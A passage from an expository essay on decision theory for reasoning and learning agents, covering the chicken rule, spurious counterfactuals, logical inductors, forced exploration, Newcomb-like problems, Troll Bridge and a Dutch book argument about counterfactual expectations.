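The chicken rule is a more direct repair. The agent first looks for an action it can prove it won't take. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov proposed the rule, and Slepnev (2011) builds an agent around it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. If this agent finds no such action, it looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one.

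The rule is less reckless than it looks, because an agent with a sound proof system never has to act on it. If the system proved that the agent won't take the 10, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. The system also can't prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". It can already prove from the world program that taking the 10 pays 10, and the two statements together would imply that the agent won't take it. The agent is therefore left with the correct payoffs. Slepnev shows that the same argument leads the agent to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

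The guarantee covers only worlds in which the system can prove a payoff for every action. Slepnev's agent also needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has. A commenter on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes that, with an oracle, the agent doesn't need a separate chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen's search order is one way to get the same effect without that rule.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately undermine its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule.

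*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule a hack and argues that it doesn't even block every spurious proof. Suppose an agent pictures a number exactly when it is about to choose that number. From a scan of its brain, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose the 10, it would picture 10 as well, which is a contradiction, so we could prove that choosing the 10 leads to any payoff at all.

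This objection doesn't work against Slepnev's agent. If the system can prove that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing the 10 would involve picturing 10, the system can also prove that the agent won't choose the 10. The oracle would report that proof, and the agent would take the 10. The objection is more serious for an agent with limited time, which may find the spurious payoff before the proof about its own choice.

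### When the agent is only nearly sure

An agent that works with probabilities can evaluate each bill by its conditional expectation, which requires dividing by the probability of taking that bill. If the agent is certain to take the 5, the calculation for the 10 becomes 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that this happens for every untaken action if the world is deterministic and the agent's model of it is accurate enough.

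Any real agent has some doubt about what its hardware will do. That doubt makes the division possible, but the answer may still be a bad guide. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the better action only if a cosmic ray hits its circuits. Suppose the repair would cost $8. If the agent learned that it was taking the 10, it would expect to end up with $2, so it prefers the 5. This estimate may be accurate for the rare cases in which the agent takes the 10, but in those cases the damage causes the choice. The agent could take the 10 without any damage, but it never does, because it expects only $2.

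People also make strange predictions about things they know they won't do. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone about to take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction does her no harm because the $5 really is worse, whereas the agent's strange prediction is about the better bill.

### Bets that nobody settles

Logical inductors face this problem even though they are very good at learning patterns. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes them in terms of a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. By definition, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from this market while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept underpricing some recognisable kind of true statement, a trader could profit repeatedly, so such errors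 can't last.

The conditional probability of a statement is the probability of "both the statement and the condition" divided by the probability of the condition, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might assign 0.12 to "both" and 0.01 to the condition, a ratio of 12. If the condition has probability 0, the definition sets every conditional probability to 1. So if the agent assigns probability 0 to taking the 10, then conditional on taking it, the agent assigns probability 1 both to getting 10 and to getting 0.

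*Logical Induction* proves that conditional probabilities behave like those of a logical inductor with the condition added as an axiom. But if a program has finished and output 5, there is a proof that it did not output 10. Adding "it output 10" as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case. Logical inductors do keep some probability on every statement that has no disproof, but the statement that an agent took an action it provably didn't take has one.

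*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how a bad estimate can persist. An agent faces the five-and-ten problem in every round and takes the bill with the higher conditional expectation. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to keep the conditional expectation of the 10 below 5.

For example, the rich trader might offer a contract for $1 that pays whatever the agent gets if it takes the $10, and refunds the $1 if it doesn't. The contract would be worth $10 if the agent took the $10, so better-informed traders buy it. But they have too little money to move the price much, so it stays near $1, the agent takes the $5, and everyone gets a refund. The rich trader can repeat this every round without losing money, and the better-informed traders never earn enough to correct the price.

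A commenter on the essay suggests adding traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. The reply is that the rich trader would still lose money only if the agent actually took the 10, not merely because the market considered this possible. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme that scores traders only on what they predicted for the action the agent took. (Garrabrant inductors are logical inductors.) He expects this scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals too, and indeed a false prediction about an untaken action would never lower a trader's score.

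According to another comment on the essay, an inductor could solve this particular problem if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and respected the basic rules of logic, because it could then use the proof that taking the 10 pays 10. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove its actions' payoffs and has to generalise from past rounds.

### Forcing the improbable action

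Forced exploration makes some of the conditional bets pay out. In one version, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a threshold, ε. If the market's probability for the 10 drops below ε, the agent takes the 10, and anyone who bet against this loses. The probability therefore can't stay below ε, just as Slepnev's agent can't prove that it won't take the 10. But this agent does sometimes take the 10, while Slepnev's agent never has to carry out its threat to do so.

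Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent takes the 10 in about one round in a hundred. If the rich trader has $900 and sells ten contracts per round at $1, it loses $90 each time the agent takes the 10. After ten such losses, which take about a thousand rounds, it has no money left. Traders who price the 10 correctly gain what it loses, and the agent switches to the 10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reaches the same result by using numbers that look random to the agent to decide when it explores. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. With ε = 0.01, it takes the $5 in about 100 of 10,000 rounds, so it earns about $500 less than if it always took the $10. An agent stuck on the $5 would earn $50,000 less.

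This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Suppose it explored in every hundredth round on a known schedule. In round 57, it would know that no trial was due. The rich trader could price the 10 correctly in every hundredth round and hold the price at $1 in all the others. The trader would lose nothing, and the agent would take the 5 in 99 of every 100 rounds. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that can recognise its trials may treat them as a separate case and not apply what it learns from them to its other choices. They recommend a rule under which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

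Keeping the agent ignorant in this way can deprive it of useful information. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* sets up a test problem in which the agent makes an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. If the agent ignores the observation, every action keeps a positive probability, so it can calculate all of its conditional expectations. But the observation may also contain useful facts, for example that the $10 bill is a forgery. If the agent uses the observation and learns that it won't explore, some actions have probability zero, and their conditional expectations are undefined again.

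Hiding the trial from the agent can also hide it from anyone trying to predict the agent, which matters when the payoff depends on the prediction.

### A device for defining counterfactuals

One commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack and thinks good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. An agent that has not finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, because it might still find a good argument for any option. The commenter would like a theory based on this natural uncertainty.

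The objection is clearest when the agent chooses only once. With ε = 0.01, an agent that would otherwise take the 10 loses 5 cents on average by randomizing, and it has no later round in which to use what it learns. The random trials serve only to make the expected payoff conditional on taking the 5 well defined, which isn't a reason to take the 5.

Another commenter asks why almost all bandit algorithms explore, if exploration is a hack. The answer in the discussion is that a bandit problem has many rounds, and what an agent learns in the early ones helps it later. Such an agent would need to explore even with a perfect theory of counterfactuals. Another participant agrees that exploration is a hack but is content to rely on it for now, and regards what counterfactuals are as a separate question.

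The reply is right about repeated problems, but it doesn't show that an agent that relies on conditional expectations would choose to explore. To value the information it would get from trying the 10, the agent has to estimate what it would see if it took the 10, and the rich trader can control that estimate too. If the market assigns probability 1 to the 10 paying $1, the agent expects to learn nothing from trying it, so it won't choose to, however many rounds remain. A forced trial doesn't depend on that estimate.

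## When the trial changes the payoff it is meant to measure

A forced trial shows the payoff of an action that nobody, including the agent, expected. If the agent then takes the action regularly, others can expect it, and the payoff may change. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. An occasional random theft may have a high payoff, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But an agent that steals regularly won't get the job.

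Suppose the job pays 10 a day and a theft brings in another 5. The employer checks the agent's program every morning and sends the agent home if it is more than 5% likely to steal. An agent that steals at random on one day in a hundred keeps the job. Its record shows an average of 10 on honest days and 15 on days with a theft. Both averages are accurate, and more trials would only make them more precise. But if the agent acts on these averages and decides to steal every day, the employer sends it home every day and it earns nothing.

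In the bandit problems of the earlier sections, an action's value depended only on the world, but here it also depends on the agent's policy. The agent needs to know the payoff of stealing under a policy of stealing, but its trials measure that payoff under a policy of near-perfect honesty.

### A prediction that random trials don't affect

Garrabrant's example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* turns the five-and-ten problem into a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets a reward for taking the $10 bill, but a much larger one for being predicted to take the $5 bill. The prediction is the probability that the agent's own market gives to taking the $5 bill, so the predictor is no more powerful than the agent.

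Suppose the agent receives the value of the bill plus $100 times that probability, and takes the bill it doesn't favour one round in a hundred.

| The agent's habit | Probability the market gives to the 5 | Payoff from taking the 5 | Payoff from taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Usually takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

Whichever bill the agent habitually takes, taking the 10 pays 5 more than taking the 5. The market has no way to identify trials, so its prediction is the same in a trial as in any other round and adds the same amount to the payoff from either bill. The agent therefore learns to take the 10, and its average payoff falls from about 104 to about 11. The agent has a record of its higher earlier payoffs, but it only compares the two bills under its current habit and never compares one habit with another.

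In the previous section, forced exploration worked against the rich trader only because the market couldn't foresee the trials. For the same reason, the trials here give no evidence of how the prediction depends on the agent's habit.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power who tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the agent usually cooperates, a random defection gets it 5, because the opponent expects cooperation and cooperates too. The agent starts to defect more often, the opponent learns to predict this, and both end up with 1. From then on, a random act of cooperation gets the agent 0, so further trials don't lead it back to cooperating.

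### Which policies a learner can settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this problem in general. They define a Newcomb-like decision process as one in which the payoff and the agent's next situation can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation.

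Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the experiment may well favour careful driving. But once many such cars drive carefully every day, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports that drivers already bully timid self-driving cars.

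They analyse value-based learners, which keep an estimate of each action's payoff and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box adds 5. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. Taking one box then pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5, so taking both is always better by 5. The average payoff of the whole policy is

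p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest, at 10, if the agent always takes one box, and lowest, at 5, if it always takes both.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected payoff available to an agent following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it ends up taking only the actions that look best. Under any other policy, some action has a higher expected payoff than one the learner is taking, and once its estimates reflect this, it changes its behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so if the learner settles, it settles on the policy with the lowest payoff. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Causal decision theorists, who compare actions while holding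 the prediction fixed, would say the learner is right to take both boxes.

An agent that explores less can do better here. If it stops exploring while it habitually takes one box, it may never discover that taking both pays 5 more. It can then go on earning 10 per round, while an agent that keeps exploring ends up with 5.

Some learners never settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to one of the two cities. Death knows the traveller's policy but can't foresee a coin toss, so he goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Surviving pays 10 and meeting Death pays 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which pays 5 on average. An agent that picks whichever city looks better, apart from rare trials of the other, can't settle on a coin toss. While it favours Damascus, Death waits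 there, so Aleppo comes to look better. The agent then switches, and so does Death. Even if the agent spends half its rounds in each city over the long run, it meets Death nearly every time, because Death knows which city it currently favours.

A softmax learner has a better chance, because it takes each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated payoff, and it sharpens its preference over time. Bell and colleagues simulated one in a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5. When its preference sharpened slowly enough, the learner reliably found the best policy, choosing Aleppo two-thirds of the time.

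In the Repellor Problem, a constructed case with three actions, a softmax learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Near that even mix, an action pays more the more often the agent takes it, so a learner that slightly favours one action sees it pay more and moves further from the mix. The payoffs also depend on a cycle, in which each action pays more the more often the agent takes the next one, so the learner can't settle anywhere else.

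Failing to settle isn't always bad for the agent. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the agent took the action that looked best in 99% of rounds. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper starts to look best. In the simulations the agent kept changing its favourite, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it never settles. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action equally often, which loses 3 per round on average. The agent that keeps changing its favourite mostly draws, so it loses only about 0.1 per round.

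### A troll that punishes experiments

In all of these problems, the payoff depends on how likely the agent is to take an action. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem where the payoff depends on why the agent takes the action. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The payoff is 0 for staying, 10 for crossing safely, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge.

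For an agent that learns from experience, the troll can treat exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Suppose the agent explores in one round out of a hundred, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In the other rounds, it crosses if it expects a payoff above 0 from crossing.

| | Agent that first expects 5 from crossing | Agent that first expects −1 from crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | Crosses | Stays |
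| Typical total over 200 rounds | 1,970 | −10 |
| Long-run estimate of crossing | 9.9 | −10 |

The optimist crosses because it expects to gain, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the payoffs confirm its optimism. It loses 10 on an occasional exploratory crossing, but this hardly changes its average (though a loss at the start might permanently convince it not to cross). The pessimist crosses only when it explores, so the troll blows up the bridge every time, and each trial makes the pessimist more confident that crossing is bad. It is right about its exploratory crossings, but it would get 10 if it crossed because it expected to gain.

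A lack of data can explain why an agent doesn't know the payoff of an action it never tries. But the pessimist will have crossed about 5,000 times after a million rounds, and it would have lost less by never exploring.

### The proof that crossing is bad

An agent that reasons about its own program can do worse, because it refuses to cross no matter what it believes at the start. In this version, the agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that relies on it could cross because of a worthless proof.

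Eisenstat's original version, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, has the simplest agent that shows the problem. The agent crosses if arithmetic proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise it stays. Let P be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves P.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's program lets it cross only if arithmetic proves "if I cross, I get 10".
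4. Arithmetic then proves that crossing pays both −10 and 10. Since it can't pay both, arithmetic also proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. But arithmetic can check the proof in step 3 and the agent's program, so it also proves that the agent crosses. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if arithmetic proves P, then P is true.
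8. Arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

If arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone believes, it can't also prove that crossing pays 10. The agent therefore stays and gets 0, although the troll destroys the bridge only if arithmetic is inconsistent. (The essay applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter notes that this isn't valid in general, and the order of the steps above avoids it.)

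This agent needs a proof before it crosses, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the essay accepts that the agent has to stay. But the essay says it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, because the agent is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The mistake does more harm to an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and uses the chicken rule, which makes it cross at once if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two expectations are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

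Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so crossing can't have looked better. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent does get −10. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and stays.

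This argument never uses the agent's probability that its logic is consistent. The proof puts the expected payoff conditional on crossing at −10 even if that probability is 99.9%, which would otherwise seem to make crossing worth about 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. The size of the loss doesn't matter either. If the agent would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion, it would still stay, because it would be certain of that loss if it crossed.

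Experience doesn't prevent this failure. *Troll Bridge* describes a logical inductor that explores and faces the problem repeatedly. It may cross for a long time and get 10 almost every time, apparently learning that crossing is safe, but stop once it finds the proof. The essay leaves out the derivation for this case. One commenter doubts that the argument works for an agent that can search only a limited number of proofs. The reply is that it should, under some extra assumptions, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem covers reasoners with limited resources.

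The agent can't simply drop the chicken rule, because the rule protects it from the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge* calls this a catch-22, since the rule that blocks one kind of bad proof makes another possible.

### Is the troll fair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the learning version is unfair, because randomised trials are a basic way of finding out what causes what, and nobody should expect good results in an environment that punishes an agent for running them. Trolls can also target most standard bandit algorithms. Some add a bonus to an action's estimated payoff for what the agent might learn from it, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus exceeds some threshold. People could fail too, if the troll punished anyone who crossed because they felt like doing something unusual.

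Demski agrees about learners in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, but thinks the proof version is a real problem. He looks for a case where the agent fails whatever it believes at the start, yet still seems to have a way out. The learning version doesn't meet the first condition, because the optimist crosses. A harsher troll could punish anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings. Every learner would then fail, because none could build up that record, but there would be no way out and nothing wrong with how they reason. In the proof version, the agent fails with any prior, yet it seems that it could cross safely.

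Some readers of *Troll Bridge* defend the agent. One argues that its reasoning is sane because it would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. The author answers with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by exposing her queen. She would be wrong to reject the move on the grounds that only weak players expose their queens and a weak player would bungle the checkmate.

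The defender replies that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate may reasonably follow a rule against risking her queen. The author accepts this, and agrees that a move that looks weak can be evidence of more weak moves to come. The author still objects to circular reasoning, in which a move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks bad. The author grants that the agent that demands proof may be reasoning sanely, since it would take a risk only if its logic had failed. But the probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, and it has no independent reason to think that crossing is a mistake.

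Another commenter separates the agent's point of view from an observer's. Someone who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the consistency of the logic controls what the agent does, not the other way round. The commenter therefore thinks the agent shouldn't use the observer's inference to decide whether to cross.

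### Random beliefs instead of random actions

A troll can punish exploration only if it can tell an exploratory crossing from an ordinary one. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that a Thompson sampler might avoid this punishment, because it has no separate exploration step and always acts as if the world it has sampled were the real one.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to a world where crossing yields 10 and 0.9 to one where crossing yields −10. It draws the first world about once in ten rounds, and in those rounds it crosses because crossing is best in that world. A troll that looks only for a separate exploration step leaves the bridge alone, so the agent gets 10, rules out the second world and crosses from then on.

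A commenter points out that the agent still randomises, and the essay's author accepts that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action. The agent starts with probability 0.1 for the first world, so the expected value of crossing is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. This troll would therefore blow up the bridge at the first crossing, and the agent would never cross again. If the agent had started with probability 0.6 for the first world, the expected value would be 2 and it would have crossed safely. Thompson sampling therefore has the same weakness as ordinary exploration because its success depends on the agent's prior.

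### Exploring early enough for others to see

For Newcomb-like problems, a more direct remedy is to let predictors foresee the trials. The difficulty is doing this without letting the agent foresee them too, since the agent would then again have to estimate the payoffs of actions it knows it won't take.

*Predictable Exploration* relies on a logical inductor improving in stages. An early stage decides whether to explore when it can't predict the outcome itself, but anyone who has computed for longer can work out what it will do.

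This helps with Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent but understands in general how the agent decides. The agent can simulate the predictor and work out whether the $1,000,000 is in the opaque box. It then takes both boxes, since that adds $1,000 either way. The predictor knows the agent reasons this way and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to simulate the predictor might have got $1,000,000.

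*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* compares two ways of exploring in Newcomb's problem. With ordinary exploration, the predictor can't foresee the trials, so an agent that usually takes both boxes finds the opaque box empty when it tries taking only that box. If an early stage decides on the trials, the predictor can foresee them. A trial of one box then pays $1,000,000, and a trial of both pays $1,000. The agent also uses its early-stage beliefs to compare the actions, so it learns to take one box.

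An agent that relies on its early beliefs can't use what it works out later. Suppose that taking both boxes earns a bonus of $2,000,000 on days when a certain huge number is prime, and the agent can check this only at a late stage. If it gives the bonus a 10% chance at the early stage, it expects $201,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one. It therefore takes one box every day, even when taking both would have paid at least $2,001,000. The essay proposes passing on only the parts of the late knowledge that reveal nothing about the agent's own action. However, its author later added a note that the article has major flaws and the theorem doesn't quite work as stated.

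Predictable trials of single actions can also fail in games. If the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma can see that the agent is about to cooperate, she may defect, and the agent learns not to cooperate. *Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests trying whole policies. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the agent's estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. The early stage chooses the policy, and a later stage supplies the estimate. An opponent who predicts that the agent will use NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, so the agent can learn that the policy gives good payoffs.

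The essay points out some gaps in this plan. Some logical inductor agents would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd opponent might cooperate only when the agent tries even more generous policies, which would train the agent to be exploitable. It is also unclear how early the agent should commit, since an inductor has poor judgement in its earliest stages. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has to decide early enough for the predictor to foresee its choice, but late enough to have learned that the predictor is reliable. A commenter on the essay argues that such a moment probably exists for logical inductors, but probably not for agents that rely on proofs.

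Early exploration alone won't get the agent across the bridge if the troll can also detect early trials. One idea, so far only a sketch, is to explore at every stage of the inductor's run. If the troll punishes only trials chosen at stage 100, a crossing chosen at stage 99 succeeds and shows that the bridge can hold. But a troll that punishes trials at every stage would defeat this too.

### Keeping two estimates apart

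A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggests that the agent might also avoid the problem by stopping its search before it finds the proof. The reply is that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop so early that its other conclusions would be unreliable, including the conclusion that it should stop.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the agent choose by comparing counterfactual expectations instead of conditional ones. The counterfactual expectation for crossing is the payoff the agent believes crossing would bring if it crossed. Demski wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in situations that actually arise, but he would keep them as separate quantities so that a proof about one doesn't automatically change the other.

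The argument for the probabilistic agent assumes that, given a proof that crossing leads to −10, the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule. This step fails if the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10. Even with such a proof, the agent could cross because it believed that crossing would yield 10, and the troll would then have no reason to blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore no longer make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without the proof, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, so it never actually differs from the counterfactual one.

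A commenter worries about an agent that could prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect 10 from it. Demski accepts this as necessary for crossing, and replies that the agent would never find such a proof. The troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two estimates differ, but that would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations. Agents that do decide that way don't cross, so nobody could cross safely. Demski would rather learn counterfactual expectations from experience, for example from many safe crossings of similar bridges, than deduce them from proofs. He has not yet constructed an agent that does this.

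## Payoffs that no trial can reveal

Demski hopes that an agent can learn its counterfactual expectations from experience. But *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives an example in which this seems to fail, even if the agent has taken every action many times and seen every payoff clearly.

The example is a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The small box always holds 1. The large box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box (one-boxing) and nothing if she expects it to take both (two-boxing). The agent has received 10 every time it one-boxed and 1 every time it two-boxed, even in rounds when it chose at random, because the predictor foresees those choices too.

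One-boxing therefore has a value of 10 and two-boxing a value of 1. The agent can't tell from its record what two-boxing would have paid in a round where it one-boxed.

### Two hypotheses about the boxes

According to the fixed-box hypothesis, the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the boxes, so taking both always adds 1. If the agent gives probability p to one-boxing, it expects the large box to be full with the same probability. Its counterfactual expectations are then

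one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 1.

According to the linked hypothesis, the contents of the large box would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. The counterfactual expectations are then

one-boxing: 10

two-boxing: 1.

| Probability of one-boxing | Fixed-box: one-boxing | Fixed-box: two-boxing | Linked: one-boxing | Linked: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
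| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses predict the same payoff for that action and differ only about the other one, so the agent learns nothing from the round. An agent that mostly believes the fixed-box hypothesis two-boxes and gets 1, as both hypotheses predict. It would one-box only to learn something, but once it has settled on one-boxing, both hypotheses predict 10, so the trial has no value of information.

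An agent that is unsure what it will do seems to have a better chance of learning. At p = 0.5, the fixed-box hypothesis gives an expected payoff of 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, but the agent gets either 10 or 1. The linked hypothesis gives the correct payoff for whichever action the agent takes.

However, this doesn't refute the fixed-box hypothesis. If the agent one-boxes and gets 10, it concludes the large box was full and raises its estimate for two-boxing from 6 to 11. If it two-boxes and gets 1, it concludes the large box was empty and lowers its estimate for one-boxing from 5 to 0. Only its estimate for the action it took has to match the payoff it received. The estimate of 11 is for an action it didn't take, so nothing it sees later can contradict it.

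Opening both boxes after the round wouldn't help either. After a one-boxing round, they would hold 11 in total. Someone who believes the contents are fixed whatever the agent chooses would say that the agent could have had all 11, while someone who believes the contents are linked to the choice would reply that the 10 was there only because the agent was going to leave the small box alone.

Under both hypotheses, one-boxing rounds yield 10 and two-boxing rounds yield 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them never change, whatever the agent does. An agent that only took A also couldn't tell the good world from the bad one, but it could have found out by trying B once. An agent that keeps two-boxing because it believes the boxes are fixed earns 1,000 over a thousand rounds, while one that keeps one-boxing earns 10,000.

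### Bets settled by belief and bets that are refunded

In a logical inductor, traders with better predictions are supposed to take money from the others. Suppose fixed-box traders set the prices and the agent is equally likely to take either action. A contract that pays whatever one-boxing would bring then costs 5, and the same kind of contract for two-boxing costs 6. A trader who believes the linked hypothesis buys the one-boxing contract and sells the two-boxing contract.

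| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing contract, bought at 5 | Pays 10, a gain of 5 | Price falls to 0, a loss of 5 |
| Two-boxing contract, sold at 6 | Price rises to 11, a loss of 5 | Pays 1, a gain of 5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |
| Total if the contract for the untaken action is refunded | 5 | 5 |

The trader gains on the contract for the action the agent takes and loses the same amount on the contract for the other action. No observation can settle the second contract, and its price still reflects the market's belief that the boxes were fixed. If the trader traded only one of the contracts, it would gain 5 half the time and lose 5 the other half. Demski suspects that no strategy lets linked traders profit, but leaves the question open.

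With conditional bets, a bet on the payoff of two-boxing is void if the agent one-boxes, and both sides get their money back. The linked trader then gains 5 in every round at these prices. The fixed-box traders run out of money, and the agent learns to one-box.

Ordinary conditional bets would bring back the Troll Bridge problem, though, because their prices have to agree with any proof about what an action leads to.

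Demski would like a new kind of contract that includes the refund as a basic rule and whose price need not follow such a proof. With this contract, the market could keep pricing crossing as safe if no real crossing ever ended in an explosion. This would mean rejecting the usual formula for conditional probability even where there is no division by zero. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because a market that refunds every bet on an action learns nothing about it. Demski thinks the chicken rule would do no harm here, since the agent might also cross because the contracts favoured crossing, which would break the troll argument. Nobody in the discussion has constructed such a contract.

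### A defence of the stubborn belief

Sam Eisenstat, who found the Troll Bridge problem, once defended the agent that keeps believing in fixed boxes. According to Demski, he argued that such an agent may think the predictor rewards experiments. The agent would never one-box to get that round's payoff, so every 10 it has received from one-boxing came from an experiment. It can consistently believe that one-boxing pays 10 as an experiment but would pay 0 if it one-boxed to get the payoff.

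This predictor would be the reverse of the troll that punishes exploration. The agent could test its belief only by one-boxing for its own sake, which it won't do while it holds that belief.

Demski agrees that learning is impossible if the predictor works this way. But he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule under which the agent never abandons the fixed-box hypothesis in the ordinary problem. An agent should be able to learn that a $10 bill is worth more than a $5 bill by trying both, and he thinks the fixed-box hypothesis prevents the same kind of learning here.

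A rule that favours the linked hypothesis may have its own drawback. If the predictor did reward only experiments, an agent that one-boxed for its own sake would get 0 per round, while the stubborn agent would get 1 by two-boxing. Demski leaves open how serious this is. He says Eisenstat later gave up the more permissive view of counterfactuals because of an argument about bets.

### Losing money by holding two expectations

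A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. It adds that philosophers still dispute what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument is sound.

Demski uses a Dutch book to argue that an action's counterfactual expectation should equal its conditional expectation. The argument depends on when the agent bets. Before choosing, the agent treats its upcoming action like any other uncertain fact, so it values a bet on one-boxing by what happens in rounds where it one-boxes. While choosing, it values each option by its counterfactual expectation.

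Suppose the agent believes the boxes' contents are fixed and assigns probability 0.5 to one-boxing. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is 5, and its conditional expectation is 10. A bookmaker offers a contract that pays the round's payoff minus 5 if the agent one-boxes, and nothing if it two-boxes.

1. Before choosing, the agent values the contract at 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5. The bookmaker asks for 1, and the agent buys it.
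2. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 0.5.
3. If the agent considers one-boxing, it expects a payoff of 5, so the contract seems worth 5 − 5 = 0. If it considers two-boxing, the contract pays nothing.
4. Selling therefore looks better whichever action it takes. The agent sells, and has lost 0.5.
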